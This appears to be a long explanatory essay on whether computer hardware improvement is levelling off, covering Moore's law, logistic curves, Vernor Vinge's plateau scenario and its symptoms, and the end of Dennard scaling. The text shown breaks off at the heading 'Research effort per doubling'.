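# A plateau in computer hardware and the signs of it in software

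## Exponential growth, saturation and what hardware trends measure

For about fifty years computer hardware improved exponentially, multiplying by a roughly constant factor in each equal period. Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first microprocessor on a single chip, had 2,300 transistors, the switches that make up digital circuits. Five decades later a leading chip had 54 billion, according to *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021). That is between 24 and 25 doublings, or one about every two years. Nothing physical grows like this forever, and forecasters have long asked what a plateau, or levelling off, would look like and how early anyone could recognise it. The answer depends on which measure of hardware they mean. Several measures improved together for so long that people got used to treating them as one, but they no longer improve together.

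### Moore's law in 1965 and 1975

Most of the discussion goes back to Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965 and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that in any given year, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past some point defects become so likely that the share of working chips drops and the cost per component rises. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 in 1965, estimated that it was doubling about every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975. He also expected the cost of making each component to fall to a tenth within five years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based his forecast on a line drawn through only five data points.

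It held anyway, and ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since the first planar transistor of 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that gave less of the chip's surface to wiring and insulation and more to working components. He saw no near obstacle to bigger chips or finer lines, but the densest memory designs already wasted so little space that he expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. This is consistent with the 640-fold gain from larger chips and finer lines, which over sixteen years is a doubling every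 1.7 years.

Moore revised his law because he expected one kind of inventiveness to run out. The number of components per chip still grew exponentially, but more slowly, because other sources of growth remained.

The two-year version became the standard one. Carver Mead gave the law its name, and the industry came to treat it as a timetable, which the Computer History Museum describes as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sources still word the law differently. Intel's *Press Kit* states that the number of transistors doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If a chip's cost stays the same while its transistor count doubles, the cost per transistor halves, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) presents this fall in cost as what Moore observed. People can now disagree about whether Moore's law still holds, without getting any facts wrong, because some are measuring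 transistor counts and others cost.

### Five quantities under one name

The number of *transistors per chip* is still rising. Shrinking transistors got harder more than a decade ago, and manufacturers have since kept up density by using new materials and building transistors upward. They also join several pieces of silicon into one large package. Each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, is still named after a length, such as 5 nm, but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review points out that this length no longer corresponds to anything on the chip. A smaller number in the name is not evidence of a proportional improvement in speed, energy use or cost.

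Cost per transistor has stopped falling. In the early decades it dropped by 20% to 30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review dates the end of the decline to about 2012, on a chart whose data run only to 2016. Evidence for later years comes from Milind Shah of Google, who reported at an industry conference in 2023 that cost per transistor stalled at the 28 nm node, which went into mass production around 2012, and has stayed flat from one generation to the next. Or-Bach, the chip executive who relayed Shah's result, had predicted the same in 2014. Or-Bach's company sells an alternative to shrinking transistors, so his agreement is weaker evidence than the finding from Shah, whose employer designs chips and would benefit from lower costs. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that the cost is rising,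 from about $5.40 per billion transistors at the 5 nm node of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to about $11 at its coming A16 node. The estimate comes from a private model with a wide margin of error, and Bajarin puts more weight on the rise than on the dollar figures.

*Clock speed*, the number of steps a processor takes per second, flattened first. *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors that a Stanford University group published in 2012, shows that clock speed rose about 200-fold between Intel's 80386 of the 1980s and its Pentium 4. It stagnated after 2000, mainly because faster clocks used too much power, a problem that became severe when Dennard scaling (the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power) broke down. Single processor cores still got faster with each new design because engineers found ways to do more work in each step. Clock speed alone would therefore have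 suggested that computing reached a plateau around 2000, when nearly every other measure was still improving.

Growth in *operations per joule*, the amount of calculation per unit of energy, has slowed but not stopped. From the 1950s to about 2000, the figure doubled every 1.57 years, a trend named after the researcher Jonathan Koomey. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found that it had doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000. Over a decade, the earlier rate gives an 80-fold gain and the later rate a 14-fold gain. For the specialised chips that run AI, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years.

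*Operations per dollar* is the measure a buyer cares about, and it is still growing fast, at least for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, divided the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, but then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A forecaster who looked only at the first eighteen months could have mistaken the lull between two products for the end of the trend. These figures use the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, and real programs often get much less.

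A dollar buys more calculation every year even though it buys no more transistors, partly because chips have become more specialised. A general-purpose processor uses much of its circuitry to be ready for any task, whereas an AI chip uses it for the few operations that AI programs repeat many times. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review calls such specialised hardware the only known way to keep raising performance per dollar and per watt. High profit margins can also absorb a rise in the cost of transistors. Bajarin puts the gross margin on AI processors in the mid-70s per cent, so making the chip accounts for only about a quarter of what the customer pays.

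The world's total computing power grows whenever people spend more on hardware, whether or not the hardware improves. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, the remaining factor of roughly 1.7 comes from increased spending. Total computing power could therefore keep growing for some time after hardware stopped improving, until the money ran short.

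### The logistic curve and its hidden ceiling

The standard picture of growth that levels off is the logistic curve, an S-shape that the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s and 1840s to describe populations. Call the growing quantity x and its ceiling K. The curve follows from the assumption that the growth rate, meaning the proportion by which x increases per unit of time, is

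r(1 − x/K)

where r is the rate at the very beginning. While x is tiny next to K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost purely exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks to nothing. The table follows a quantity that starts out doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, and counts the time from the moment it reaches 1% of its ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate as a share of r | Years since the 1% mark |
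|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 7 |
| 50% | 50% | 13 |
| 90% | 10% | 20 |
| 99% | 1% | 27 |

The slowdown is almost invisible for most of the first seven years. A quantity that now stands at 100 grows at 99% of its original rate if its ceiling is 10,000, and at 90% if its ceiling is 1,000. Hardware data are far too imprecise to detect that difference of nine percentage points. Epoch AI's central estimate of the doubling time for performance per dollar is 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Slowing growth by a tenth would raise the central estimate to 1.9 years, well inside that interval. Yet on this curve a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling is only about six years from the midpoint, where its growth rate has fallen by half.

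More accurate measurements of early growth may do little to show where it will level off. Three perfect measurements at any stage would determine the whole curve if the process were known to be exactly logistic, but *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data give no reason to assume that exact shape. The paper constructs an S-curve that grows purely exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling. Before that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Real processes can behave like this. For example, early adopters of a technology may differ so much from everyone else that their enthusiasm is no guide to how many others will follow.

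People still fit S-curves to half-finished trends, and the estimated ceilings tend to be too low. A fitted curve tends to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues advise reading an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow abruptly. Their main example is the geologist M. King Hubbert's 1956 prediction that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and a growing number of papers predicted an imminent peak. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) reports the same bias toward low ceilings in more than 15,000 of Modis's own fits, although he favors the method. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, even though he had corrected it for the bias.

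The uncertainty shrinks once the bend is visible. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), an earlier study of about 35,000 simulated fits, gives a rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20% nine times out of ten. This is useful to historians but comes rather late for anyone who wants warning of a plateau, because by the halfway point the percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its original value.

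Growth in computing is more complicated because it combines several S-curves. Moore's cleverness factor was close to its ceiling in 1975, while line widths kept shrinking for decades. Clock speed flattened as designers began putting several processor cores on a chip. Modis describes how a new curve often starts where an old one ends, so the total keeps rising. A plateau in one component therefore does not imply a plateau in the total. Smooth growth in the total is also no evidence that another curve will follow when the current one flattens.

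Knowledge from outside the data series does improve a forecast. Sandberg and colleagues tested this by estimating the ceiling of a known logistic curve from five noisy early points, repeating the test 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 when the forecaster did not know the initial growth rate and 1.04 when he did, though any single estimate could miss by far more. For hardware, physics supplies some outside knowledge. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and at the slower pace since 2000 computers would need several more decades to reach that limit. But hardware could sooner reach a limit in money, or in what engineers can invent and organise. Those limits can't be calculated from a formula, so signs of them have to be found in the work people do with computers. This is why some forecasters, among them the writer and computer scientist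 Vernor Vinge, looked for symptoms of a plateau in software.

### How software and hardware depend on each other

Software is a reasonable place to look for signs of a plateau because programmers have always expected machines to improve. A program written today will run faster on next year's computer, unchanged, provided the new machine executes the same instructions more quickly. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, people in almost every field write more complicated algorithms and rely on Moore's law to offset the consequences. If hardware stopped improving, users would feel the full effect of that added complexity. In Penn Engineering's interview *In Question*, André DeHon, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that cheap transistors encouraged brute force where a cleverer design would have worked. He offers the MP3 format as an exception, because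 its compact encoding made digital music practical about a decade before hardware growth alone would have. One example does not establish a rule, but it suggests that software could keep improving for a while through clever designs that programmers had not needed while hardware was improving.

Hardware also depends on software. No one can draw a circuit of several billion transistors by hand, so engineers design and test chips with programs that run on the previous generation of chips. In 1965 Moore suggested that "design automation procedures" might turn a logic diagram into a finished layout without special engineering. Processors' benchmark scores also depend partly on software, since a compiler must translate each test program into the machine's instructions. On one test in *CPU DB*, scores rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because newer compilers handled a single repetitive loop better.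 So if programmers reached the limit of what they could manage, chip design would suffer too, and no one could tell from slower progress in chips alone whether the shortage of ideas began with the hardware engineers or with the people who write their tools.

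## Vernor Vinge's plateau scenario and its list of symptoms

Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, is best known for predicting the opposite of a plateau. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, forecast that technology would produce intelligence greater than human within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity because he thought nobody could foresee what would follow it. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He worked out the plateau scenario as the exception to this forecast, a world in which machine minds never came.

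### The 1993 essay

Vinge discussed two reasons why machine minds might stay out of reach. The first was that running a program might never amount to having a mind, as the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued on different grounds. The second was that the brain might do far more calculation than most researchers assumed. At an August 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do much more calculation than generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

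At one doubling every two years, hardware would close a ten-billion-fold gap in about 66 years. The brain's complexity would therefore only delay machine minds, unless hardware growth also stopped. Vinge wrote that if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful machines that no one knew how to improve. Digital processing of sound and images might be superb, but no computer would ever "wake up". Vinge expected people to see this as both a golden age and the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted.

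Clock speed leveled off in the early 2000s, but the main obstacle was power consumption rather than the design work Vinge expected. Anyone who checked his prediction against clock speed in 2005 would have counted it as a success even though the cause was different.

Vinge knew that one technology levelling off is little evidence of a general plateau. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, describes a talk of February 1995 in which Vinge told computing professionals that long trends outlast the individual technologies behind them, and that the trends in computing would continue for another three decades. A plateau in overall progress is therefore hard to reach, because every successor technology has to fail too. But a problem that designers couldn't solve would stall all the successors at once, because the same profession, using the same kinds of design program, has to develop each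 of them.

### Four scenarios in April 2005

Vinge returned to the plateau in April 2005, in a talk at the annual conference of USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems. Vinge (2005) began by advising his listeners to distrust all extrapolated trends, however sophisticated, and any single grand projection. They should instead work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. His example of this method, called scenario planning, was the work on future oil prices by the founders of the Global Business Network, a consultancy. He admitted that scenarios can't cover every surprise, but he hoped they would make people more flexible. People who recognise early which future they are heading into can take its opportunities, or perhaps prevent it.

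Exponential growth can collapse, level off or continue, and Vinge built one scenario on each of these. He called the collapse scenario "The Machines Stop". He doubted that faulty software could cause it as long as people used a variety of programs. He worried more about semiconductors, because they are in nearly everything and some are so alike that one threat, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could disable them all. If growth continues, hardware improves at least long enough to bring about the Singularity. A fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", matches none of the three curves. It requires only a few more years of better hardware and what Vinge called spectacular and malignant improvements in software.

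The plateau scenario has the title "Legacy Software Forever", after the old programs that people keep using because replacing them is too costly or risky. Vinge gave two possible causes. Hardware engineers might run out of inventiveness, or programmers might find that they could not manage complexity above a certain limit. He then listed what an observer might see as growth levelled off:

- Software would become more and more bloated, with less and less payoff.
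- The number of possible inventions that nobody makes would grow exponentially, a saying that Vinge credited to Steve Edelson.
- Enormous software projects would fail.
- The best that a software system could achieve would rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of the hardware would add the same fixed amount.
- Physics and materials science would eventually flounder as a result of these problems, and the hardware trends would flatten.
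- Some hardware would very likely keep improving while the rest levelled off, above all simple, large structures such as memory and signal-processing circuits, and the consumer electronics that use them.

Vinge noted that the symptoms would depend on the cause, but he did not match them up in his notes. Bloat and failed projects fit the limit on complexity, since in that case hardware is still improving and programmers can't make good use of it. They fit a shortage of hardware inventiveness much less well. If chips stopped improving first, new computers would no longer make up for wasteful programs, and programmers would have a strong reason to trim them. Growing bloat would therefore be a sign that hardware engineers had not run out of ideas.

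Vinge imagined that once hardware and software had both stopped improving, some programmers would be relieved to finally have time to do things right. He suspected that they were being naive, and that programming would become, even more than it already was, a choice between searching through old code and rewriting what already existed. Programming is like this in his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, which is set thousands of years after such a plateau.

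### What changed in the later talks

Five months later, at a conference called Accelerating Change, Vinge shortened the scenario to a few lines. He had listed the logarithmic rule as a symptom in April, but this time he gave it as the reason for the failure. He kept the list to three symptoms, including a new one, that demand for hardware would not keep up with Moore's law. In February 2007 he described the scenario more fully at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he now attributed the plateau to a general inability to "do the software" and called the period that followed the Age of Failed Dreams.

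| Sign | April 2005 | September 2005 | February 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloat with shrinking payoff | symptom | absent | absent |
| Failure of large software projects | symptom | symptom | symptom |
| Inventions or insights left unmade | symptom | absent | result of rapid progress |
| Logarithmic rule | symptom | cause | absent |
| Weak demand for better hardware | absent | symptom | symptom |
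| Hardware research held back | symptom | symptom | symptom |
| Simple, regular hardware improves longest | symptom | absent | symptom |
| Software still made by software engineering | absent | absent | symptom |

Failed projects and hampered research are the only symptoms on all three lists. Vinge does not explain in the notes why he dropped bloat, but it fits poorly with the new symptom of weak demand, because a program that needs twice the memory gives its users a reason to buy more. Edelson's law had been a symptom of the plateau, but Vinge's 2007 explanation of it makes a growing stock of missed insights a sign of growth. He blamed the missed insights on technology moving too fast for human minds to keep up, and thought slower progress might give people time to catch up.

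Some differences between the talks may mean little. The talks survive on Vinge's web pages as slide notes, mostly phrases rather than arguments, and he may have dropped a symptom because he had less time to speak. The 2007 talk is better documented because the Long Now Foundation also recorded it and published a summary.

Vinge never thought a plateau was the more likely future. In April 2005 he called the Singularity the most likely outcome short of disaster, and he repeated this in September, adding that it was "not at all a sure thing". He put the same statement at the top of the 2007 notes to warn anyone who read them out of context. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) judged that hardware was still on track and kept his window of 2005 to 2030. But he gave no probabilities. The most likely outcome short of disaster could still have a probability well below one half if disasters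 are likely enough or if the remaining probability is spread over several other futures.

### From failed software to stalled hardware

In the 2007 notes the symptoms form a chain, with each step helping to cause the next.

1. Software projects that try to exploit growing hardware power fail more and more spectacularly. Some fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it, and their sponsors have to walk away.
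2. Demand for more advanced hardware falls, because no one can make proper use of it.
3. Manufacturers slow down their schedules for improving it. Moore's law fails, even though no physical barrier may be in sight.
4. Basic research in materials science stagnates, partly because researchers no longer get new generations of computers to work with.
5. Simple and highly regular hardware, such as data storage, stagnates last.

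According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, Vinge thought the first step had already begun. He named the FBI, the IRS and air traffic control among the organisations whose huge software projects had not run. He expected worse from projects that aimed at total automation. He observed that human controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.

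The notes do not explain the last step. A memory chip consists mostly of one small cell repeated a huge number of times, so improving the cell improves most of the chip. A processor has many different parts, and every change to one can disrupt others. If progress is limited by people's ability to handle complexity, memory requires far less of that ability per transistor. Vinge pictured the result as a world with extraordinarily good audio-visual entertainment and very large databases, but without the software to exploit them. Human-level AI and the advances that depended on it would not arrive.

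Between 1993 and 2007 Vinge gave three different accounts of how trouble in software would reach the hardware. In the 1993 essay, engineers can't automate chip design. In April 2005, software problems hold back physics and materials research, which causes the hardware trends to flatten. In 2007, the money runs out first, and research declines after the hardware slowdown and partly because of it. All three could happen together, but the signs of each would differ. If design were the obstacle, customers would be waiting eagerly for chips that arrived late or cost too much to develop. If research were the obstacle, customers would be just as eager, but the new materials would be missing. The 2007 version is the only one in which manufacturers could make better chips but would have trouble selling them.

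The link from failed projects to falling demand seems the weakest in Vinge's scenario. A government agency that abandons a new system usually keeps the old one running, and it still needs computers for that. Many other buyers use hardware to run software that already works. Vinge expected good entertainment products to keep appearing, and people who play games or edit video pay for faster machines. Total demand would drop only if software disappointed buyers nearly everywhere at the same time, and a series of failures in very large projects doesn't establish that.

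### Lanier and Allen on software as the limit

The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier had already made a more detailed case against software in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He attacked the belief that Moore's law would improve the quality of computing as well as its quantity. He wrote that programmers do not seem to write much better software as computers get faster. If anything, he saw a reverse Moore's law, in which software grows slower and more bloated until it uses up whatever the new hardware offers. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth had made a similar complaint, now known as Wirth's law. Lanier admitted he was being a little unfair, because speech recognition and machine translation had improved.

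Lanier's example was a program that indexed all the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took about an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, he had to leave it running overnight. Part of the explanation is that with many methods, doubling the amount of data more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the data, a new computer that is twice as fast and holds twice as much data needs twice as long to go through all of it. Another part is that the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed at which a computer could read them. The example is weaker evidence of bad software than it seems, because the newer laptop presumably had many more files to index. Lanier gives no file sizes, and without them no one can say how much of the extra time was due to bad software.

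Lanier's other reasons have more to do with people. Software is brittle, by which he meant that it breaks before it bends. As a program grows, it accumulates old code and its parts clash more in small ways. Planning ahead would spare future programmers some of this trouble, but it is slow and expensive, so each programmer tends to leave the next one worse off. Moore's law adds to the pressure because companies rush out new versions to make some use of faster processors. Lanier thought it was crucial to know whether software is unwieldy because people make mistakes or because of something in its nature. He leaned toward the second explanation but supported it only with an analogy to germs, which adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He argued that the layers of software that can change quickly are also limited in how much they can change.

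Lanier's forecast differs from Vinge's on whether disappointing software reduces demand for chips. Lanier asked what would happen if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, and answered that keeping the computers running would take up the efforts of almost everyone alive, which he called "a planet of helpdesks". In this future, disappointing software creates jobs and people keep buying chips. Two observers who agreed about the state of software could therefore make opposite predictions about hardware, depending on whether they thought customers would keep paying.

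In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a different limit in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity around 2045. They argued that no one could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that this understanding was not growing exponentially. They thought a "complexity brake" was slowing it, because researchers need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the further they get into a natural system. They also argued that a wiring diagram of the brain would not be enough. In a comparison reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said that a programmer who had a bird's complete anatomy could not simulate its flight without also knowing how all the parts work together.

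*The Complexity Brake*, by Kling, quotes a passage from Allen and Greaves's article that draws a contrast close to Vinge's point about memory. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, controlled by a processor with a few different elements, whereas evolution has refined every structure and circuit in the brain individually. For Allen and Greaves, as for Vinge, size is manageable when it comes from repetition. But their brake applies to scientists trying to understand something that evolved, while Vinge's limit applies to programmers trying to manage something they built. Their argument would also hold just as well if chips kept improving without limit.

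*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, breaks the argument into three routes to human-level software: understanding the brain scientifically, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen had to show that none of the three would succeed by 2045, and AI Impacts found too little support in his article to judge his claims about the pace of progress. The part about building from scratch has held up worst, because developers trained the large AI models of the 2020s on huge amounts of data without first working out how human cognition works. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it did not hold back software as much as Allen and Greaves expected.

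Kurzweil answered within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen did not seem to have read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the book whose title he had parodied. Kurzweil had written that book to answer critics of an earlier one, who said that hardware might be growing exponentially but software was "stuck in the mud". His best-known evidence is the progress in linear programming, a technique for finding, say, the cheapest production plan that meets a set of constraints. Better algorithms had made it about 43,000 times faster, apart from any gain in hardware. This refutes the idea that software never improves, but it is weak evidence of the usual rate of improvement, because Kurzweil picked an exceptional case. Better algorithms have not sped up sorting a list, for instance, by anything like as much since the 1960s.

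### When a symptom is evidence

Vinge advised people to watch for symptoms, but he did not say in his notes how much to conclude from seeing one. The standard answer is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A symptom supports the plateau only if it is more likely under a plateau than under continued growth. Even a symptom that a plateau would produce may be weak evidence, because growth might produce it almost as often.

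Take a forecaster who gives the plateau a probability of 20% and continued growth the other 80%. She expects a certain symptom with probability 0.9 if there is a plateau and 0.8 if there is not. These figures are for illustration only. Of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 200 have a plateau, and 180 of those show the symptom. The other 800 have continued growth, and 640 of those show it too. If she then observes the symptom, she must be in one of 820 worlds, and the chance that hers has a plateau is

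(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

The symptom appeared, as the plateau scenario predicted, and her estimate of the probability of a plateau rose from 20% to 22%. A symptom with a probability of only 0.5 under a plateau, but 0.05 under growth, would have raised it to 71%. The change depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.125 in the first case and 10 in the second. The absence of the common symptom would have changed her estimate more than its presence did, cutting it to 11%, because only 20 of the plateau worlds lack the symptom, against 160 of the growth worlds.

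Several of Vinge's symptoms, including wasteful software and large project failures, seem likely to appear even if hardware keeps improving. The best evidence for this is in his own April 2005 talk. There he predicted that as the Singularity approached, with hardware still improving, software would become so wasteful that it would make the most extravagant programmers of 2005 "look like Scrooge". He also expected people to take on what he called mongo projects, very large ones whose customers can't specify what they want but are sure they will recognise success when they see it. Many of these would probably fail. Lanier's point about rushed new versions implies that hardware growth is itself a partial cause of bloat. Vinge reported in 2010 that hardware was on schedule, despite the failures he had cited in 2007.

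More careful wording can make a symptom more informative. A growing industry would start more big projects each year, and so have more big failures, even if programmers were getting no worse. The number of failures is therefore weak evidence, and the *proportion* of projects of a given size that fail would be stronger evidence. Memory use can rise for good reasons, so the informative part of Vinge's phrase about bloat is "less and less payoff". He set no thresholds or dates for any of these symptoms, so an observer can nearly always find a few examples that seem to fit.

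Adding up weak symptoms helps less than it might seem. If the forecaster saw five independent symptoms like the first one, her estimate would rise from 20% to 31%. But Vinge's symptoms aren't independent, least of all in the 2007 version, where one leads to the next. Old code that nobody understands can make a program bloated and also make the project to replace it fail, so counting the bloat and the failure as separate confirmations partly counts the same fact twice.

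The symptoms Vinge added later would better distinguish the two futures. He expected that as the Singularity approached, software engineering would cease to be the general way of making software, and much programming would come to resemble training or teaching. In the Age of Failed Dreams, engineers would go on writing software much as before. Weak demand for better chips would also be hard to reconcile with continued growth if it lasted for years, though an ordinary recession can depress sales for a while. In the 2007 chain of events, demand falls before manufacturers slow down, so weak demand could serve as a warning, while stagnation in materials research would only confirm a plateau that had already begun.

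## The end of Dennard scaling and the question of hardware inventiveness

The first of Vinge's two possible causes of a plateau was that hardware engineers would run out of inventiveness. When he gave his talk in April 2005, chip designers were losing their easiest source of progress. For about thirty years, making a transistor smaller had also made it faster and cut its power consumption. Then the power savings mostly stopped, and engineers had to find other ways to improve computers. The best evidence on whether they were running out of ideas is what they found and how much research it took.

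### One shrink, worked through

A transistor uses power mainly when it switches, because each switch moves a little electric charge. For a circuit that switches f times a second, the power is

P = CV²f

where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the circuit takes up per volt. The voltage is squared because a higher voltage moves more charge and also spends more energy on each unit of it.

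In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues showed that if designers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, its power falls in proportion to its area. Suppose they reduce both to 0.7 of their old values, so that each transistor takes up about half the area. Capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 of what it was, or about half. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run its clock 40% faster without getting hotter.

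The result is much worse if the voltage can't fall.

| After one shrink | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times faster | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

If voltage stays fixed and clock speed rises, two shrinks quadruple the heat from each square millimetre, as Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) also calculated in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*. Even if clock speed stays the same, each shrink adds 40% to that heat.

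The industry had never followed Dennard's rule exactly. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005), manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations, until the mid-1990s, and then reduced it roughly in line with transistor size for only a few more generations. They also doubled the clock speed in each generation, although faster transistors alone would have raised it only about 1.4 times. Power per unit area rose 30-fold in two decades. Part of the power crisis therefore came from the race for clock speed, which designers could abandon.

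### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should block all current, but heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get across anyway. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. According to Dennard and colleagues, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts increases leakage about tenfold at the temperature of a working chip, so lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 volts would multiply the leakage by about 100. Shrinking the transistor doesn't help, because the energy that heat gives an electron depends on the temperature, not on the transistor's size. Dennard pointed out this problem in his original paper.

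Designers can lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage. This saves energy but makes the transistor switch more slowly, because the difference between the two voltages drives it. By the 90 nm node, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage already made up a significant part of total power. Dennard and colleagues concluded that lowering both voltages any further would increase the power needed for a given speed. Some of the leakage was deliberate, because a chip uses the least power overall when leakage is about 30% of the power spent on switching, according to Horowitz and colleagues.

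A second obstacle arose at about the same time, in the thin layer that insulates the gate. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts its minimum thickness at about seven atoms, below which significant current leaks through. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 2006 that this layer could not get thinner unless a new insulating material succeeded. In 2007 manufacturers introduced hafnium-based insulators, which can be thicker for the same electrical effect, and transistors kept shrinking.

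Engineers overcame one of the two obstacles within a couple of years but have never fully overcome the other, the voltage limit. A lack of inventiveness is an unlikely explanation for that limit, because the physics of heat explains it well and people in the same industry were solving a related problem at the time. Vinge's first cause, in which engineers run out of ideas or fail to manage complexity, does not cover a physical barrier to one part of their progress.

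### Many cores, dark silicon and specialised circuits

Once faster clocks used too much power, designers put several processor cores on each chip. If two cores replace one, each running at half the speed, and the slower pace lets the voltage fall to 0.7 of its old value, the power formula shows that they do the same work for about half the power. Dennard and colleagues estimated that going from the 65 nm to the 32 nm node would allow four times as many cores for the same total power, each about 32% faster. Total performance would be 5.3 times higher, compared with eight times for two ideal shrinks under the old rule.

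In theory the loss is modest, but only programs whose work can be divided among cores get the benefit. If a tenth of a program's work has to happen in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Old programs no longer ran much faster on new machines without changes. They often had to be rewritten, and parallel programs are harder to get right. The hardware limit therefore made software more complex. Someone who saw software using new chips poorly in 2010 might have blamed the programmers, as in Vinge's second cause, although the problem had started with the limit on lowering chip voltage.

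Extra cores did not solve the heat problem either. If power per unit area rises 1.4-fold with every shrink, after three shrinks a chip with the same power budget can run only about a third of its transistors at once. Engineers call the rest dark silicon. In 2011 several research groups projected that dark silicon could reach 50% to 80% of a chip at the 8 nm node.

Because some circuits had to stay off most of the time, designers specialised them for particular tasks, such as decoding video, and switched each one on only when a program needed it. A specialised circuit also saves the energy that a general-purpose processor uses to organise its work. Such a processor uses 20 to 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to handle one instruction, but only about one to do the 16-bit multiplication it calls for. The Tensor Cores that Nvidia added to its chips in 2017 each carry out 64 multiplications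 and additions in every clock cycle. If one 30-picojoule instruction triggers all 64, the overhead is about half a picojoule for each.

Designing specialized chips required plenty of inventiveness, but some of the gain can come only once. In an Intel processor core of the late 2010s, control circuitry took up about 30% of the silicon and arithmetic 21%. In the second version of Google's AI chip, control took up 2% and arithmetic 39%, so there is little control circuitry left to cut.

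### Research effort per doubling

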